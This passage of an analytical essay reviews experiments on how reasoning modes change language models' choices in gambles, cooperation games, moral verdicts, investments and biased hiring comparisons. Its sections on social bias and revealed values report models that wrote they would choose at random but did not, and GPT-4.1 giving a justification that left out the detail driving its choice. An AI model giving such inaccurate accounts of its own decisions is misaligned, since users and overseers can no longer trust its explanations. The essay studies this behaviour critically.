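Ge and colleagues also looked for the source of the split by comparing ordinary and reasoning versions of open models from the Qwen and Olmo families. The reasoning versions came closer to *economicus*, and the researchers conclude that training in mathematical reasoning is the key difference. But the developers of Olmo-3-7B trained its conversational version from a checkpoint that had already received some reasoning training, and it still behaved like a conversational model. Perhaps the later training undid the earlier training, or perhaps a model has to write out its reasoning as it answers. Comparing separate models can't show which explanation is right.

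Mathematical training may also change how a model interprets the question. Someone who has practised thousands of probability exercises may treat "which would you choose?" as a request to calculate an expected payoff. If the reasoning models did this, they calculated correctly, but their answers are weak evidence of how much risk they would take.

### When a model has to explain its choice

The gambles study used three instructions, which required the letter A or B alone, the letter plus one brief sentence of explanation, or the letter plus a brief mathematical explanation. If more deliberation makes choices more rational, the mathematical explanation should have led to the most rational choices.

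Most models came closer to *economicus* when they had to explain their answer in a sentence than when they gave only a letter, but conversational models often moved away again when the explanation had to be mathematical. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved away from *economicus* with either kind of explanation. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and two open reasoning models barely changed, and two others changed only when asked for a mathematical explanation.

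Ge and colleagues suggest that asking for mathematics makes models without mathematical training wordier but no more rational. That would be a good explanation if the models did the mathematics before choosing, but the instructions mention the answer letter first. If a model follows this order, its choice can be affected only by the request for mathematics, perhaps because the request makes the question look like an exercise, and not by the mathematics it writes afterward. Ge and colleagues didn't test whether it mattered if models chose or explained first.

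The benefit of a short reason also contrasts with Wilson and Schooler's jam study, where giving reasons moved students' ratings further from the experts' ratings. The people in the gambles study didn't receive every version of the instructions, so nobody knows whether a one-sentence explanation would have moved them in the same direction.

### Cooperation in people and in models

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed* (2012), David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people who decided faster in a game about sharing money were more likely to cooperate. They concluded that people may cooperate by intuition and that reflection can make them selfish. Decision speed alone is weak evidence for this, because people who decide quickly may differ in other ways from people who decide slowly.

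Later studies disagreed about whether intuition makes people more cooperative. Rand's own meta-analysis, *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (2016), supported the idea. In Capraro and Cococcioni's *Rethinking Spontaneous Giving*, from the same year, extreme time pressure and mental depletion made people more self-interested. In the meta-analysis that De Neys cites, preventing deliberation had an effect of only about 3%. A model whose cooperation drops sharply when it reasons is therefore not reproducing a large or well-established human pattern.

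Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, gave several models the same kind of game. Four players each have 100 points and either keep them or put them into a common pot, which doubles and is then split evenly. If k of the other three contribute, a player ends up with

50(k + 1) points by contributing, or 100 + 50k by keeping

A player always gets 50 points more by keeping than by contributing. Yet if all four contribute, they get 200 each, and if nobody does, they get 100 each. Li and Shirado also used a two-player version, the prisoner's dilemma. The table shows how often models cooperated in 100 trials, without reasoning and then with it.

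| Models | What differs | Prisoner's dilemma | Four-player game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Separate models | 95, then 16 | 96, then 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | Separate models | 96, then 3 | 100, then 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | Separate models | 3, then 0 | 23, then 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Thinking off, then on | 100, then 96 | 99, then 93 |

The large drops in cooperation all come from comparing separate models. In Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the only model whose thinking could be switched on and off, thinking lowered cooperation by four and six percentage points. The effect was clearer when the model chose how many of its 100 points to give to a partner who had none, and the average gift fell from 41 to 32. Direct answers aren't necessarily generous, since DeepSeek-V3 gave them and almost never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. Li and Shirado suggest that the cooperative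 answers come from training on human feedback, which developers can increase or reduce.

They did find large effects within one model by changing the prompt. GPT-4o cooperated in 96% of trials when it answered in one step and in 33% when it had to write 15 steps of reasoning. Asking it to reflect on its answer and respond again lowered cooperation by about 58%. But these prompts did more than let the model reason for longer. A request to answer again can suggest that the first answer was wrong, and this one also told the model to "consider the outcomes", which draws attention to the points. In one five-step example, GPT-4o's last step included ensuring its self-interest, although the game's instructions did not tell players to maximize their points. As with the gambles, reasoning may have led the model to treat an open question as a problem about payoffs.

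Reasoning had mixed effects on models' willingness to pay to punish players who treat others badly. If it simply made models more selfish, they would all have punished less. o1 did punish less than GPT-4o, acting against someone who had taken points from a third player in 59% of trials rather than 98%. But DeepSeek-R1 and Claude with thinking on punished more than their non-reasoning counterparts in two of the three punishment games.

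It is also unclear whether the reasoned choices corrected a mistake. When four copies of a model played ten rounds together, groups of GPT-4o earned an average of 3,932 points, and groups of o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 did better than its GPT-4o partners by exploiting them. Whether deliberation improved the choice depends on whether it is judged by a single round, the player's rank within the group, or the group's final earnings.

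### Nudges in an online shop

*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested the analogy on models that operate a web browser. The agents shopped in a simulated online supermarket for a meal with friends, choosing one of two products in each of six categories. Six models, each with reasoning off and with reasoning set to high, made 3,600 shopping trips in all.

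Some agents found one product in each pair already selected. Others saw that one of the products had the highest customer satisfaction in its category. Nudge theorists class a preselected option as a Type 1 nudge because it works on people who don't stop to think. They class information about other customers as a Type 2 nudge because people have to consider it. Halimeh and colleagues therefore predicted that reasoning would weaken the first nudge and strengthen the second. The nudges favoured each product equally often, so an agent that ignored them would choose the favoured one half the time.

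Both predictions held on average. With reasoning on, the estimated probability of choosing the preselected product fell from 92% to 86%, and the probability of choosing the product with the best customer rating rose from 96% to 98%. This is among the best evidence for the analogy because the theory predicted effects in opposite directions and each comparison used the same model with reasoning on and off.

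The effects were uneven, though. In Gemini 3.5 Flash, reasoning cut the share choosing the preselected option from 84% to 48%, which removed the option's pull. In GPT-5.4-mini, it raised the share following the customer rating from 91% to 99%. Some other models, including both Claude models, were already at 100% in some conditions and could not go higher. A successful check on automatic choices would have brought the average to 50%, but it was still 86%.

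The effect of the customer rating also has a simpler explanation that doesn't require a theory of two systems. The agents knew little about the two brands of pasta except a picture, a short description and which one customers liked best. A shopper who thinks harder about which to buy has good reason to rely more on the rating. The effect of the preselected option is harder to interpret, because an agent might keep that option to save effort or because it takes the selection as part of what the user wants.

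Halimeh and colleagues justified treating reasoning off and on as stand-ins for the two systems by having the models count letters in words. Accuracy rose from 80.3% with reasoning off to 99.3% with it on. This shows that reasoning helps with a task that takes several steps in sequence, but not that an answer without reasoning is an intuition. An agent shopping on a website also produces text and actions over many steps, so even with reasoning off, its purchase isn't strictly a direct answer.

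The agents responded more strongly to both nudges than the people in the original experiment by Ingendahl and colleagues (2021) did. How much those people liked effortful thought made only a small and inconsistent difference. The dual-process pattern was therefore clearer in the models than in the humans, although switching on a model's reasoning differs from comparing people with different habits of thought.

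### Impossible statistics

Checking whether a number makes sense ought to be a job for deliberation. *Trust, but Don't Verify* tested this with a workplace message thread in which four sources disagree about some figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps. In one version, an analyst who has studied 2,400 accounts puts it at 49%, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.97% to 49.03%. That can't be right. The margin for a sample of that size is about

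1.96 × √(0.49 × 0.51 / 2,400) = 0.020

or two percentage points either way, more than sixty times the margin the analyst reported.

When the researchers showed six models such a claim alone and asked them to review the statistics, the models identified this flaw in 95% to 100% of cases. (They also criticised every sound claim, so they were hardly discriminating reviewers.) In the thread, the models had to give their own estimate, and the researchers measured the analyst's influence as

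(model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's figure − average of the other sources)

The analyst's influence is 0 if the model's estimate matches the consensus of the others and 1 if it matches the analyst's figure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the analyst's 49% and a consensus of about 82%. Its reasoning included a remark that the interval was suspicious, and its final estimate was 52% to 55%. The midpoint of that range gives an influence of 0.86.

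Across the six models, an analyst who added impossible statistics to a sound description of the method gained about 74% as much extra influence as one who added valid statistics. Four of the models could run with thinking on or off, and all four had this blind spot in both modes. In three of them, thinking increased the extra weight given to a well-described method over a bare claim. The largest increase was in Qwen3 32B, where the difference in influence rose from 0.11 to 0.24.

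*Trust, but Don't Verify* suggests that the models respond to the style of careful analysis automatically, like System 1, and could check the numbers with System 2 but don't. The paper presents this as an interpretation. It fits the analogy awkwardly, because a model with thinking on is supposed to be using System 2 already. When the models did raise doubts in their reasoning, they often still endorsed the analyst. In the trials about customers, Sonnet 4.5 questioned the impossible interval 29% of the time, and it still endorsed the analyst in 48% of the trials where it did so.

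Telling the models exactly what to check had more effect. The researchers gave them a list that included comparing the reported precision with the sample size, and asked them to give less weight to sources that failed. They conclude that no prompt taught the models to tell valid statistics from impossible ones, since several also lost trust in valid statistics. Their figures are more encouraging, because the list increased the advantage of valid statistics in all six models. Valid statistics gave the analyst at most 0.10 more influence than impossible ones without the list, and between 0.11 and 0.28 more with it. This agrees with Sotala's view that deliberation corrects a person's mistake only when the person knows which rule to apply.

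## The same model's preferences with and without reasoning

Turning on thinking changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's choices in the cooperation games by only a few percentage points. Other researchers have compared the same weights with and without reasoning on moral verdicts, world events, investments and housing policy, and some found much larger changes. One group switched the thinking mode, others used a prompt that asks for reasoning, and one also asked for reasons after the choice. A changed preference is only one possible cause of a change in win rate.

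### Sharper choices and changed preferences

Economists describe noisy choices with a logistic choice model. Suppose the two options have values u₁ and u₂ for the model, in the order in which they appear. Then

P(the first option wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−[s(u₁ − u₂) + b])

The scale s measures how strongly a difference in value affects the choice. The position bias b is positive if it favours the first option and negative if it favours the second. The Bradley–Terry model is the same formula without b and with the scale absorbed into the scores, so that θ = s · u.

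Suppose the metaphors are worth 0.4 more than the surnames, order makes no difference, and the scale is 1 with thinking off and 5 with thinking on. The metaphors then win with probability 1 / (1 + e^−0.4) = 0.60 with thinking off and 1 / (1 + e^−2) = 0.88 with thinking on. The difference in value is 0.4 in both cases, but the larger scale makes the model choose the higher-valued option more often. A researcher who saw only the two probabilities might wrongly report that reasoning made the model like metaphors more.

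Lowering the temperature makes a model's choices more consistent without changing its preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* proves that picking a token at temperature τ is equivalent to adding a random disturbance, multiplied by τ, to each token's score and taking the highest. The consistency of the choices therefore depends on s/τ, where s is the scale of the scores, so lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 has the same effect as raising the scale from 1 to 5. Reasoning might make choices more consistent in a different way, for example if the model tends to write more about the option it already favors.

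A changed win rate may be only noise. An option that wins with probability 0.60 will get between 8 and 16 wins in most sets of 20 independent trials. Position bias can also make an unchanged preference look weaker. In a logistic model with a scale of 1, a utility difference of 0.4 gives the same 0.60 win probability when there is no position bias. With a position bias of 2, the option wins 92% of the time when it comes first and 17% when it comes second, so its win rate averaged over both orders falls to 54%.

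In this model, changes in scale or position bias cannot move the pooled win rate across 0.50, so a real crossing means that the difference in value has changed sign. A change on one side of 0.50 is harder to interpret, because a researcher can estimate only the product s(u₁ − u₂) from a single pair of options. A rise from 0.60 to 0.88 might mean that the scale went from 1 to 5, or that the difference in value went from 0.4 to 2. To tell these apart, a researcher needs options that vary in at least two respects, so that they can measure the trade-off between those respects separately from the strength of the response.

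### Risk and return

Investments vary in this way, and *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* uses them for that reason. Each choice is between two portfolios with a stated expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in per cent. The paper sets the value of a portfolio at

u = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

where β is the model's aversion to risk. Multiplying the scale by five multiplies the response to return and the response to risk alike. Their ratio gives β, which stays the same.

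Most of the paper measures single-token choices, which it compares with System 1. The exception is a test in which four small models explained their reasoning before choosing. That test varied a reasoning prompt rather than a thinking mode. The table shows the estimates without and then with the explanation. The last column divides the position bias by the scale, which gives roughly how many points of expected return it takes to outweigh an option's place in the list.

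| Model | Scale | Risk aversion β | Position bias in points of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039, then 0.182 | 0.0091, then 0.0050 | 4.5, then 14.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.098, then 0.237 | 0.0114, then 0.0065 | 3.9, then 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.249, then 0.260 | 0.0079, then 0.0097 | 2.9, then 8.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.311, then 0.608 | 0.0031, then 0.0039 | 1.0, then −1.9 |

The scale rose in all four models, though hardly at all in Gemma. Risk aversion fell by over 40% in two models and rose by about a quarter in the other two. Reasoning sharpened the choices in every model, but it didn't change the trade-off in a consistent direction. The reasoned estimates come without standard errors, so the smaller changes in β may not be meaningful.

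Position bias grew even faster than the scale. In Llama 3.1 8B, the raw figure rose from 0.172 without an explanation to 2.628 with one. If both portfolios were equally good, the model would pick the first one 54% of the time without an explanation and 93% of the time with one. This conflicts with the expectation that deliberation removes superficial influences. The reversal in Qwen 3 8B deserves less weight because the direction of that model's bias depends on which portfolios it is shown. When the researchers drew the pairs of portfolios at random instead of choosing them for statistical efficiency, its bias without reasoning was already about −1.

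A position bias of this size distorts choices most when the options are close in value. In the paper's test of direct answers from seven models, position decided none of the 1,260 comparisons in which one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. It decided 14% of those that traded return against risk, and 42% of those between portfolios of about equal value. A questionnaire about tasks that a model finds equally attractive would fall in the last group.

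The fitted values for Llama also show that a preference can reverse while the win rate barely changes. One example is the choice between a safe portfolio with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and a risky one with 10% and 30%. Without an explanation, the formula gives the safe portfolio a value of 3.9 and the risky one 0.9. With an explanation, the values are 4.4 and 5.0, so the preference switches to the risky one. But when the values are multiplied by the scale and position bias is left aside, the probability of choosing the risky portfolio rises only from 47% to 53%. In the invented case with the metaphors, by contrast, the win rate rose from 0.60 to 0.88 without any change in the preference.

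### Moral verdicts with thinking on and off

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, varied the thinking mode and kept the prompt the same. Five models judged 100 moral scenarios, including runaway trolleys, harmless taboos and pandemic triage. The prompt asked for a verdict, a confidence rating, a label for the ethical framework the model had applied, and two or three sentences of reasons. The verdict came first in the requested format, so the written reasons couldn't influence it. Each model judged each scenario three times per mode, and Madur compared the majority verdicts.

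| Model | Verdicts changed | Framework labels changed | Mean reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% | 532 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 19% | 912 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 15% | 2,639 |

The last column shows that the amount of reasoning with "thinking on" varied widely between models. Claude's 33 tokens are a sentence or two, while Qwen3.5 wrote several pages about the same scenarios. On the service Madur used, Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek have an on–off switch for thinking, while the other three models have budgets or levels of effort. Users can't turn thinking off completely in Gemini 3 Flash, so its comparison is between minimal and low thinking. The two models that reasoned longest changed the most verdicts, but Gemini wrote six times as much as GPT-5.5 and changed fewer. Five models are too few to tell whether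 the length of reasoning affects how many verdicts change.

Some of these changes would have happened by chance. Within a single mode, the three verdicts on a scenario disagreed in up to 7 of the 100 scenarios. If the model was evenly split on those scenarios, three verdicts would disagree 75% of the time, so seven mixed results suggest about nine such scenarios. Two separate majorities of three would then differ on about half of the nine, so four or five verdicts would change even if thinking had no effect. The eight and nine changes in DeepSeek and Qwen3.5 probably exceed this. The six in GPT-5.5 may or may not, and the single changes in Claude and Gemini are consistent with noise. The 95% interval for Qwen3.5 is 4% to 15%.

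The framework labels are noisier. Madur concludes that reasoning changes the label a model gives its rationale more often than it changes the verdict, since labels changed more often in every model. But each model chose from six labels and only two verdicts, and its label varied between repeats in 4 to 22 scenarios even within one mode. Much of the relabelling could therefore be ordinary variation on a question with several defensible answers.

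Madur also found that reasoning did not bring the models closer together overall. Krippendorff's α, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters always agree and about 0 when they agree no more often than by chance, was 0.78 with thinking off and 0.79 with it on. On the 21 scenarios where the models had disagreed with thinking off, the average number of agreeing pairs rose from 5.4 out of 10 to 6.7. The p-value for this rise was 0.026, but Madur says it would not be significant after correcting for the roughly 20 comparisons in the paper, and the 95% interval for the change in α on these scenarios includes zero.

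Another reason for caution is that Madur picked these 21 scenarios because the models disagreed about them with thinking off. Anything picked for an extreme result on one measurement tends to look less extreme on the next, so agreement would probably have risen somewhat if Madur had rerun the scenarios with thinking still off. The other 79 scenarios fit this explanation. All five models agreed on them with thinking off, but with thinking on, one model disagreed with the rest in each of four scenarios.

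The paper recommends turning reasoning on where fairness matters. This recommendation is based on ten base scenarios, each in three versions that differ in details such as nationality or age. With reasoning on, the number of scenarios with inconsistent verdicts fell from three to one in DeepSeek and from two to one in GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5, and stayed at one in the other two models. A drop of one scenario in ten isn't much to base a deployment decision on. On a similar test with ten pairs of paraphrases, Claude and DeepSeek were fully consistent without reasoning, but each had one inconsistent pair with it.

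Many of the scenarios are also textbook cases, and the models were surely trained on what philosophers have written about them. If a model has memorised an answer to the classic trolley problem, extra reasoning is unlikely to change it. Reasoning might have a larger effect on less familiar questions.

### The ladder test

Ajayi and colleagues reported that thinking made GPT-5.4's choices more coherent. Their test starts from a statement about the world, such as one about someone's finances or a country's economy. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three less desirable and three more desirable versions of each statement, making a seven-step ladder with the original in the middle. An invented ladder about a car might run from one that barely starts to one that never breaks down. After people revised some of the ladders and GPT-5.5 checked them, 100 of 146 remained.

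The models then compared every step with 30 unrelated statements. Against any one of these, a coherent chooser should pick the reliable car at least as often as the unreliable one. If p₁ to p₇ are the win rates of the seven steps against the same statement, the test requires

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ p₃ ≤ p₄ ≤ p₅ ≤ p₆ ≤ p₇

A curve with win rates of 0.05, 0.20, 0.45, 0.60, 0.55, 0.80 and 0.95 fails the test of never falling because it drops from 0.60 to 0.55 at the fifth step. Each model produced 3,000 curves, 30 for each ladder. The table gives the share of curves that never fell and the share with a statistically reliable upward trend, for the models that the researchers ran both with and without reasoning.

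| Model | Never falls, reasoning off | Never falls, reasoning on | Upward trend, off | Upward trend, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

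The gains in the GPT-5.4 family were large, and the smallest model with reasoning did about as well as the largest. Outside that family the gains were small, and GLM-4.5 Hybrid got worse. The "reasoning on" condition changed both the model setting and the prompt. The direct condition told models to reply with only a letter, while the reasoning condition told them to take their time and reason through the question. These results don't show how much each change contributed.

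The last two columns fit less easily with a simple gain in coherence, because the share of curves with an upward trend fell in all six models. A curve can pass the strict test without rising. If a model always chooses curing a disease over the car, all seven win rates are 0 and the curve never falls, and a model that always picks the car also produces a flat curve. As choices become more one-sided, small dips and gentle slopes both disappear, which would raise the share of curves that pass the strict test and lower the share with an upward trend.

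Suppose, in the logistic model, that the ladder's statement leads its rival by 0.4 in value at the bottom step and by 1.0 at the top. At a scale of 1, its win rate climbs from 0.60 to 0.73, and a slight disturbance will produce a dip somewhere. At a scale of 20, with the same values, it wins practically every trial on every step, so the curve is flat and passes. Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so random picks can't explain much of the disturbance in their data. It more likely comes from quirks in how each step is worded, and reasoning may have helped by giving the content more weight than the wording.

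That would still be a useful improvement, and the direct comparisons within a ladder also suggest it. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 Nano already preferred the better of two steps 95.8% of the time when it saw them side by side, so it didn't need to reason to learn which car was better. It lacked a consistent way of weighing cars against unrelated things. Ajayi and colleagues similarly conclude that reasoning makes an existing structure accessible rather than creating one. They point out that GPT-5.4 gained most on topics where it was already fairly coherent, going from 56% to 90% on life and species but only from 7% to 10% on religion. However, life and species has four ladders and religion has one, so the contrast may depend on a few sentences.

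### Comparing two options or judging each alone

*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect in a study of social bias. The study varied both the prompt and the form of the question. One version of the prompt ended with an instruction to reason step by step, and the other with "My answer would be:", which pushed the model to answer at once. In the comparative form of the question, the model must choose whether a school should hire Mary or James as a maths teacher. In the isolated form, the model sees one candidate and says yes or no to hiring her. The questions deliberately leave out anything that would justify an answer.

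The parity gap is the rate at which the model favours one target minus the rate for the other. It is 0 for equal treatment and 1 or −1 for complete preference, and in a forced choice a gap of 0.50 corresponds to a win rate of 0.75. The table shows a clear example, the size of the gender gaps for Llama 3.1 70B, one of ten open models in the main analysis, first without reasoning and then with it. The isolated figures are calculated from the differences that the paper reports.

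| Question set | Comparing two options | Judging each alone |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet (which sentence is more unusual) | 0.43, then 0.61 | 0.39, then 0.45 |
| RedditBias (the same, with other sentences) | 0.22, then 0.75 | 0.18, then 0.13 |
| BBQ (who did something, with no evidence) | 0.13, then 0.26 | 0.06, then 0.02 |
| DiscrimEvalGen (who gets an advantage) | 0.24, then 0.77 | 0.00, then 0.00 |
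| DecodingTrust (who said something toxic) | 0.36, then 0.95 | 0.48, then 0.22 |

Reasoning strengthened every comparative preference but had little effect on most isolated ones, and the pattern was similar across the ten models. In the isolated form, at most two models showed a significant effect of reasoning on RedditBias or DiscrimEvalGen, but reasoning changed most models' answers to the toxicity questions. Not all the preferences were for the traditionally favoured group, and on DiscrimEvalGen the models mostly favoured women.

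Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that comparison activates a latent prejudice, which reasoning then rationalises. Their data also fit a simpler explanation. Suppose a model tends to approve any candidate whose value is above zero, and that Mary's value is 2.0 and James's is 1.6. At a scale of 1, when the model judges them separately, it approves Mary 88% of the time and James 83% of the time, a gap of 5 percentage points. When it has to choose between them, the gap is 20 points. At a scale of 5, it approves both nearly always, so the gap between separate judgements disappears, but the gap in the direct comparison grows to 76 points. A change of scale alone can therefore widen the comparative gap and shrink the separate one without changing the value the model assigns to either candidate.

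This account also fits another of their results. They reworded the prompts in 54 ways for some of the models and found that preferences varied less between wordings when the models reasoned. The preference for women is still harmful, whichever parameter changed, because an employer who asks such a model to choose between an equally qualified man and woman will get the woman most of the time.

A higher scale can't fully explain the results for gpt-oss-120b, though, because multiplying a difference of zero leaves it at zero. Without reasoning, the model's gaps were between −0.03 and 0.02 on all five sets of questions. With reasoning, they ran from 0.10 to 0.85. Perhaps this model, which normally reasons before it answers, picked a letter by position or at random when the prompt stopped it from reasoning. Either habit gives a gap of about zero when both orders are pooled. If it did this, its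 direct answers were hardly answers to the question, and it would be wrong to say that reasoning changed an earlier preference for equality.

Some of the strongest comparative preferences also depend on not letting the model decline. Marcuzzi and colleagues repeated the reasoned condition with "Prefer not to answer" as a third option. The ten models chose it in 80.5% to 99.7% of cases on the BBQ questions and 38.4% to 98.0% on DiscrimEvalGen, but rarely on StereoSet. When a model picked one of the other two options, its choices were often about as lopsided as before, but a win rate of 0.88 means something different if the model would have abstained nine times out of ten.

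The models' written reasoning was a poor guide to their choices. Models sometimes wrote that they would pick at random. If they had, they would have chosen the same target about half the time after the options were swapped. On RedditBias, the ten models chose the same target in 61% to 91% of these cases. The researchers identified these claims by keyword search, which they admit is brittle, but most of the models also remained far from an even split when the prompt told them to answer at random.

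### Asking for reasons before or after the choice

A reasoning prompt indicates to the model that someone wants reasons and leads it to write text before its answer, and either could change the choice. In the gambles study, a request for a brief explanation moved most models towards the higher expected payoff, even though the instructions mentioned the answer before the explanation.

Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, used a design that can separate the two. They gave models the profile of an American homeowner or renter, including party affiliation, and asked how that person would feel about affordable housing built two miles or an eighth of a mile away. Three models (Qwen 2.5 14B, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 12B) answered in three formats: a choice alone, a choice followed by a brief explanation, and a brief explanation followed by a choice. None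 of these formats involves a thinking mode.

Since an explanation can't affect a choice that comes before it, any difference between the first two formats beyond chance must come from the request for an explanation. Perhaps the model picks a more defensible position when the prompt asks for a defense. Any further difference when the explanation comes first is due to writing the explanation or to the request for that particular order. The middle format is therefore a control, since it includes the request but no extra computation before the choice. A study that compares only direct answers with reasoned ones can't separate the effect of requesting an explanation from the effect of writing one before choosing.

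When the models explained their reasoning before answering, their answers differed from their direct answers in 20.6% to 35.3% of 360 comparisons. This is far higher than the 1% to 9% of moral verdicts that changed in Madur's study, but the two measures are different. The housing answers were on a four-point scale and any difference counted, so a move from mild to strong support counted the same as a move from support to opposition.

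Sampling noise also matters more here, because each format was run separately at a temperature of 0.7. If a model gives one answer 85% of the time and another 15% of the time, two runs of the same prompt will differ in about 26% of cases (2 × 0.85 × 0.15). Comparing two sets of choice-only runs would show how much of the disagreement comes from this noise. The amount may be modest for Qwen 2.5 14B, since in the typical group its answers had about a tenth of the variance of those from the 843 people in the original survey.

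The placebo is also imperfect because each run covered several questions, on support and on voting, at both distances. If a model explains its first choice before making its second, that explanation can influence everything after it, so only the first question in a run tests the effect of the request alone. Someone repeating the experiment could remove this problem by asking one question per run, though that would require more runs.

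The study's main measure was how much more support fell among owners than among renters when the housing moved closer. For Qwen 2.5 14B, this difference was −0.242 on the four-point scale, close to the −0.285 in the human survey. But asking about the near site first instead of the far one shifted the model's figure by 0.367, more than the whole effect. A match with people on average can therefore hide a preference that depends heavily on question order.

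### When the preference itself has moved

The logistic model suggests three requirements for claiming that reasoning changed what a model prefers. The two conditions must disagree more than repeats of the same condition do, the change must remain after separating out the effect of order, and it must be something a change of scale can't produce.

The last requirement is easiest to check with many pairs of options. The log-odds of a win rate p is ln(p / (1 − p)), and once position bias is removed, a change of scale multiplies the log-odds of every pair by the same factor. If reasoning raises the scale fivefold, a win rate of 0.60 becomes 0.88, one of 0.55 becomes 0.73, and one of 0.40 becomes 0.12. Every preference gets stronger without changing direction. If instead the 0.60 becomes 0.88 while the 0.40 becomes 0.65, the model has revised at least one of its preferences. This check requires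 win rates between 0 and 1, exclusive, so it works badly on data collected at a temperature of zero.

For a single pair, the two orders are enough to separate preference from position bias. The average of their log-odds measures the preference, and half the difference measures the bias. In the invented experiment with thinking off, the model chose the metaphors nine times out of ten when they came first and seven times out of ten when they came second. The log-odds are 2.20 and 0.85, so the preference for the metaphors is 1.52 and the bias towards the first option is 0.67. With thinking on, the model chose the metaphors 7 times out of 20. Suppose it chose them six times out of ten when they came first and once out of ten when they came second. The log-odds are then 0.41 and −2.20, so the preference is −0.90 and the bias is 1.30.

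On these numbers, the model's preference switched from the metaphors to the surnames, and its bias towards the first option roughly doubled. The switch is too large to attribute to noise if the trials are independent, and a change of scale could not have caused it. Ten trials in each order are enough to show which way the preference moved but not how far, because one more win for the metaphors when they were listed second would have changed the estimate from −0.90 to −0.49.

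## Whether either condition predicts what the model does

In the invented experiment, the metaphors have a win rate of 0.80 with thinking off and 0.35 with thinking on. These rates lead to opposite predictions about which job the model will take first from an office queue that contains both. Researchers have recorded what models go on to do, but they mean quite different things by "behaviour".

### Three meanings of behaviour

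In some studies, the behaviour is a choice in a hypothetical dilemma. The model says what it would do, but its answer has no consequences. In others, the model chooses between tasks and then has to perform the one it chose. A third group offers no choice and observes how the model does an assigned task, for example how well it writes or whether it stops to ask the user a question.

A result for one of these needn't hold for the others. A model might choose the metaphors in a questionnaire, choose them again when it has to write them, and still alphabetise surnames as carefully as it does anything else when a user gives it the list. An employer who worries that the model will shirk dull work needs to know how it handles the work it is given. For someone building an adviser that recommends one option over another, the model's stated choice is the behaviour that matters.

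### Choices in a story

Mahajan and colleagues compared what 24 models said about values in the abstract with what they chose in written dilemmas. They used 16 values drawn from principles that AI developers have published, such as privacy, truthfulness and creativity. Each model produced one ranking of the values from pairwise comparisons and another from its choices in 3,000 dilemmas. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the two rankings agree. If dᵢ is the difference between a value's two ranks, then with 16 values

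ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (16 × (16² − 1)) = 1 − Σ dᵢ² / 680

Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0.

When Llama-3.1-405B had to choose every time, the correlation between its two rankings was about 0.2, so a value's ranks typically differed by about six places. When it could answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" about the abstract values but still had to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation rose to about 0.7, a typical difference of three or four places. When models could decline to choose in both settings, the correlation fell to near zero or below for many of them.

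The rise occurred because Mahajan and colleagues left neutral replies out of the rankings, so the ranking of abstract values rested only on comparisons that the model was willing to decide. Forced answers to questions on which the model has no leaning add noise, and removing them leaves the firmer preferences, which do predict forced choices in dilemmas. The fall occurred because some models gave neutral replies in nearly every dilemma, which left too few decisions for a reliable ranking, so it doesn't show that models contradict themselves. It is still a problem for forecasting what an agent will do, because an agent that can ask its user for instructions can also decline to choose.

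The researchers also put each model's own ranking of the values into its system prompt before the dilemmas. This didn't reliably bring the model's choices closer to its ranking, and it moved the Claude models' choices further away. So a model that reasoned by first listing its values might not follow the list either, although reading a list in a prompt isn't the same as reasoning. All the "revealed" choices in this study were hypothetical, so even a correlation of 0.7 only shows a relationship between two sets of written answers.

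Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, used the same loose sense of "revealed". They asked models 23 general questions about principles, then tested each principle in concrete scenarios. The probability of following a principle changed by 0.371 on average in GPT-4.1 and 0.355 in Gemini 2.0 Flash. They left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it stayed neutral on most of the general questions.

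In one example, GPT-4.1 agreed that people put physical attractiveness ahead of financial success when choosing a partner. Playing a man called Peter, it chose the very attractive Flora over Veronica, who had average looks and earned more. Playing a woman called Kate with the same choice between two men, it chose the higher earner. When asked to justify this choice, it cited compatibility and financial stability but not Kate's sex, the only relevant detail the researchers had changed.

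This is one example, and Gu and colleagues don't report how often it happens. The general question was also about what people prioritise, so the choice GPT-4.1 made as Kate doesn't strictly contradict its answer. The omission is still striking, but GPT-4.1 wrote its justification after choosing, because someone asked for one. The justification resembles the explanations people gave for their cards in Wason's puzzle, and it is weak evidence about reasoning that a model writes before it chooses.

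Models' self-descriptions have been no better at predicting what they do. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared models' ratings of their own traits with their choices in short workplace-style scenarios (situational judgement tests). The relationship was inconsistent within individual models, and for several traits a higher self-rating generally went with less of the behaviour.

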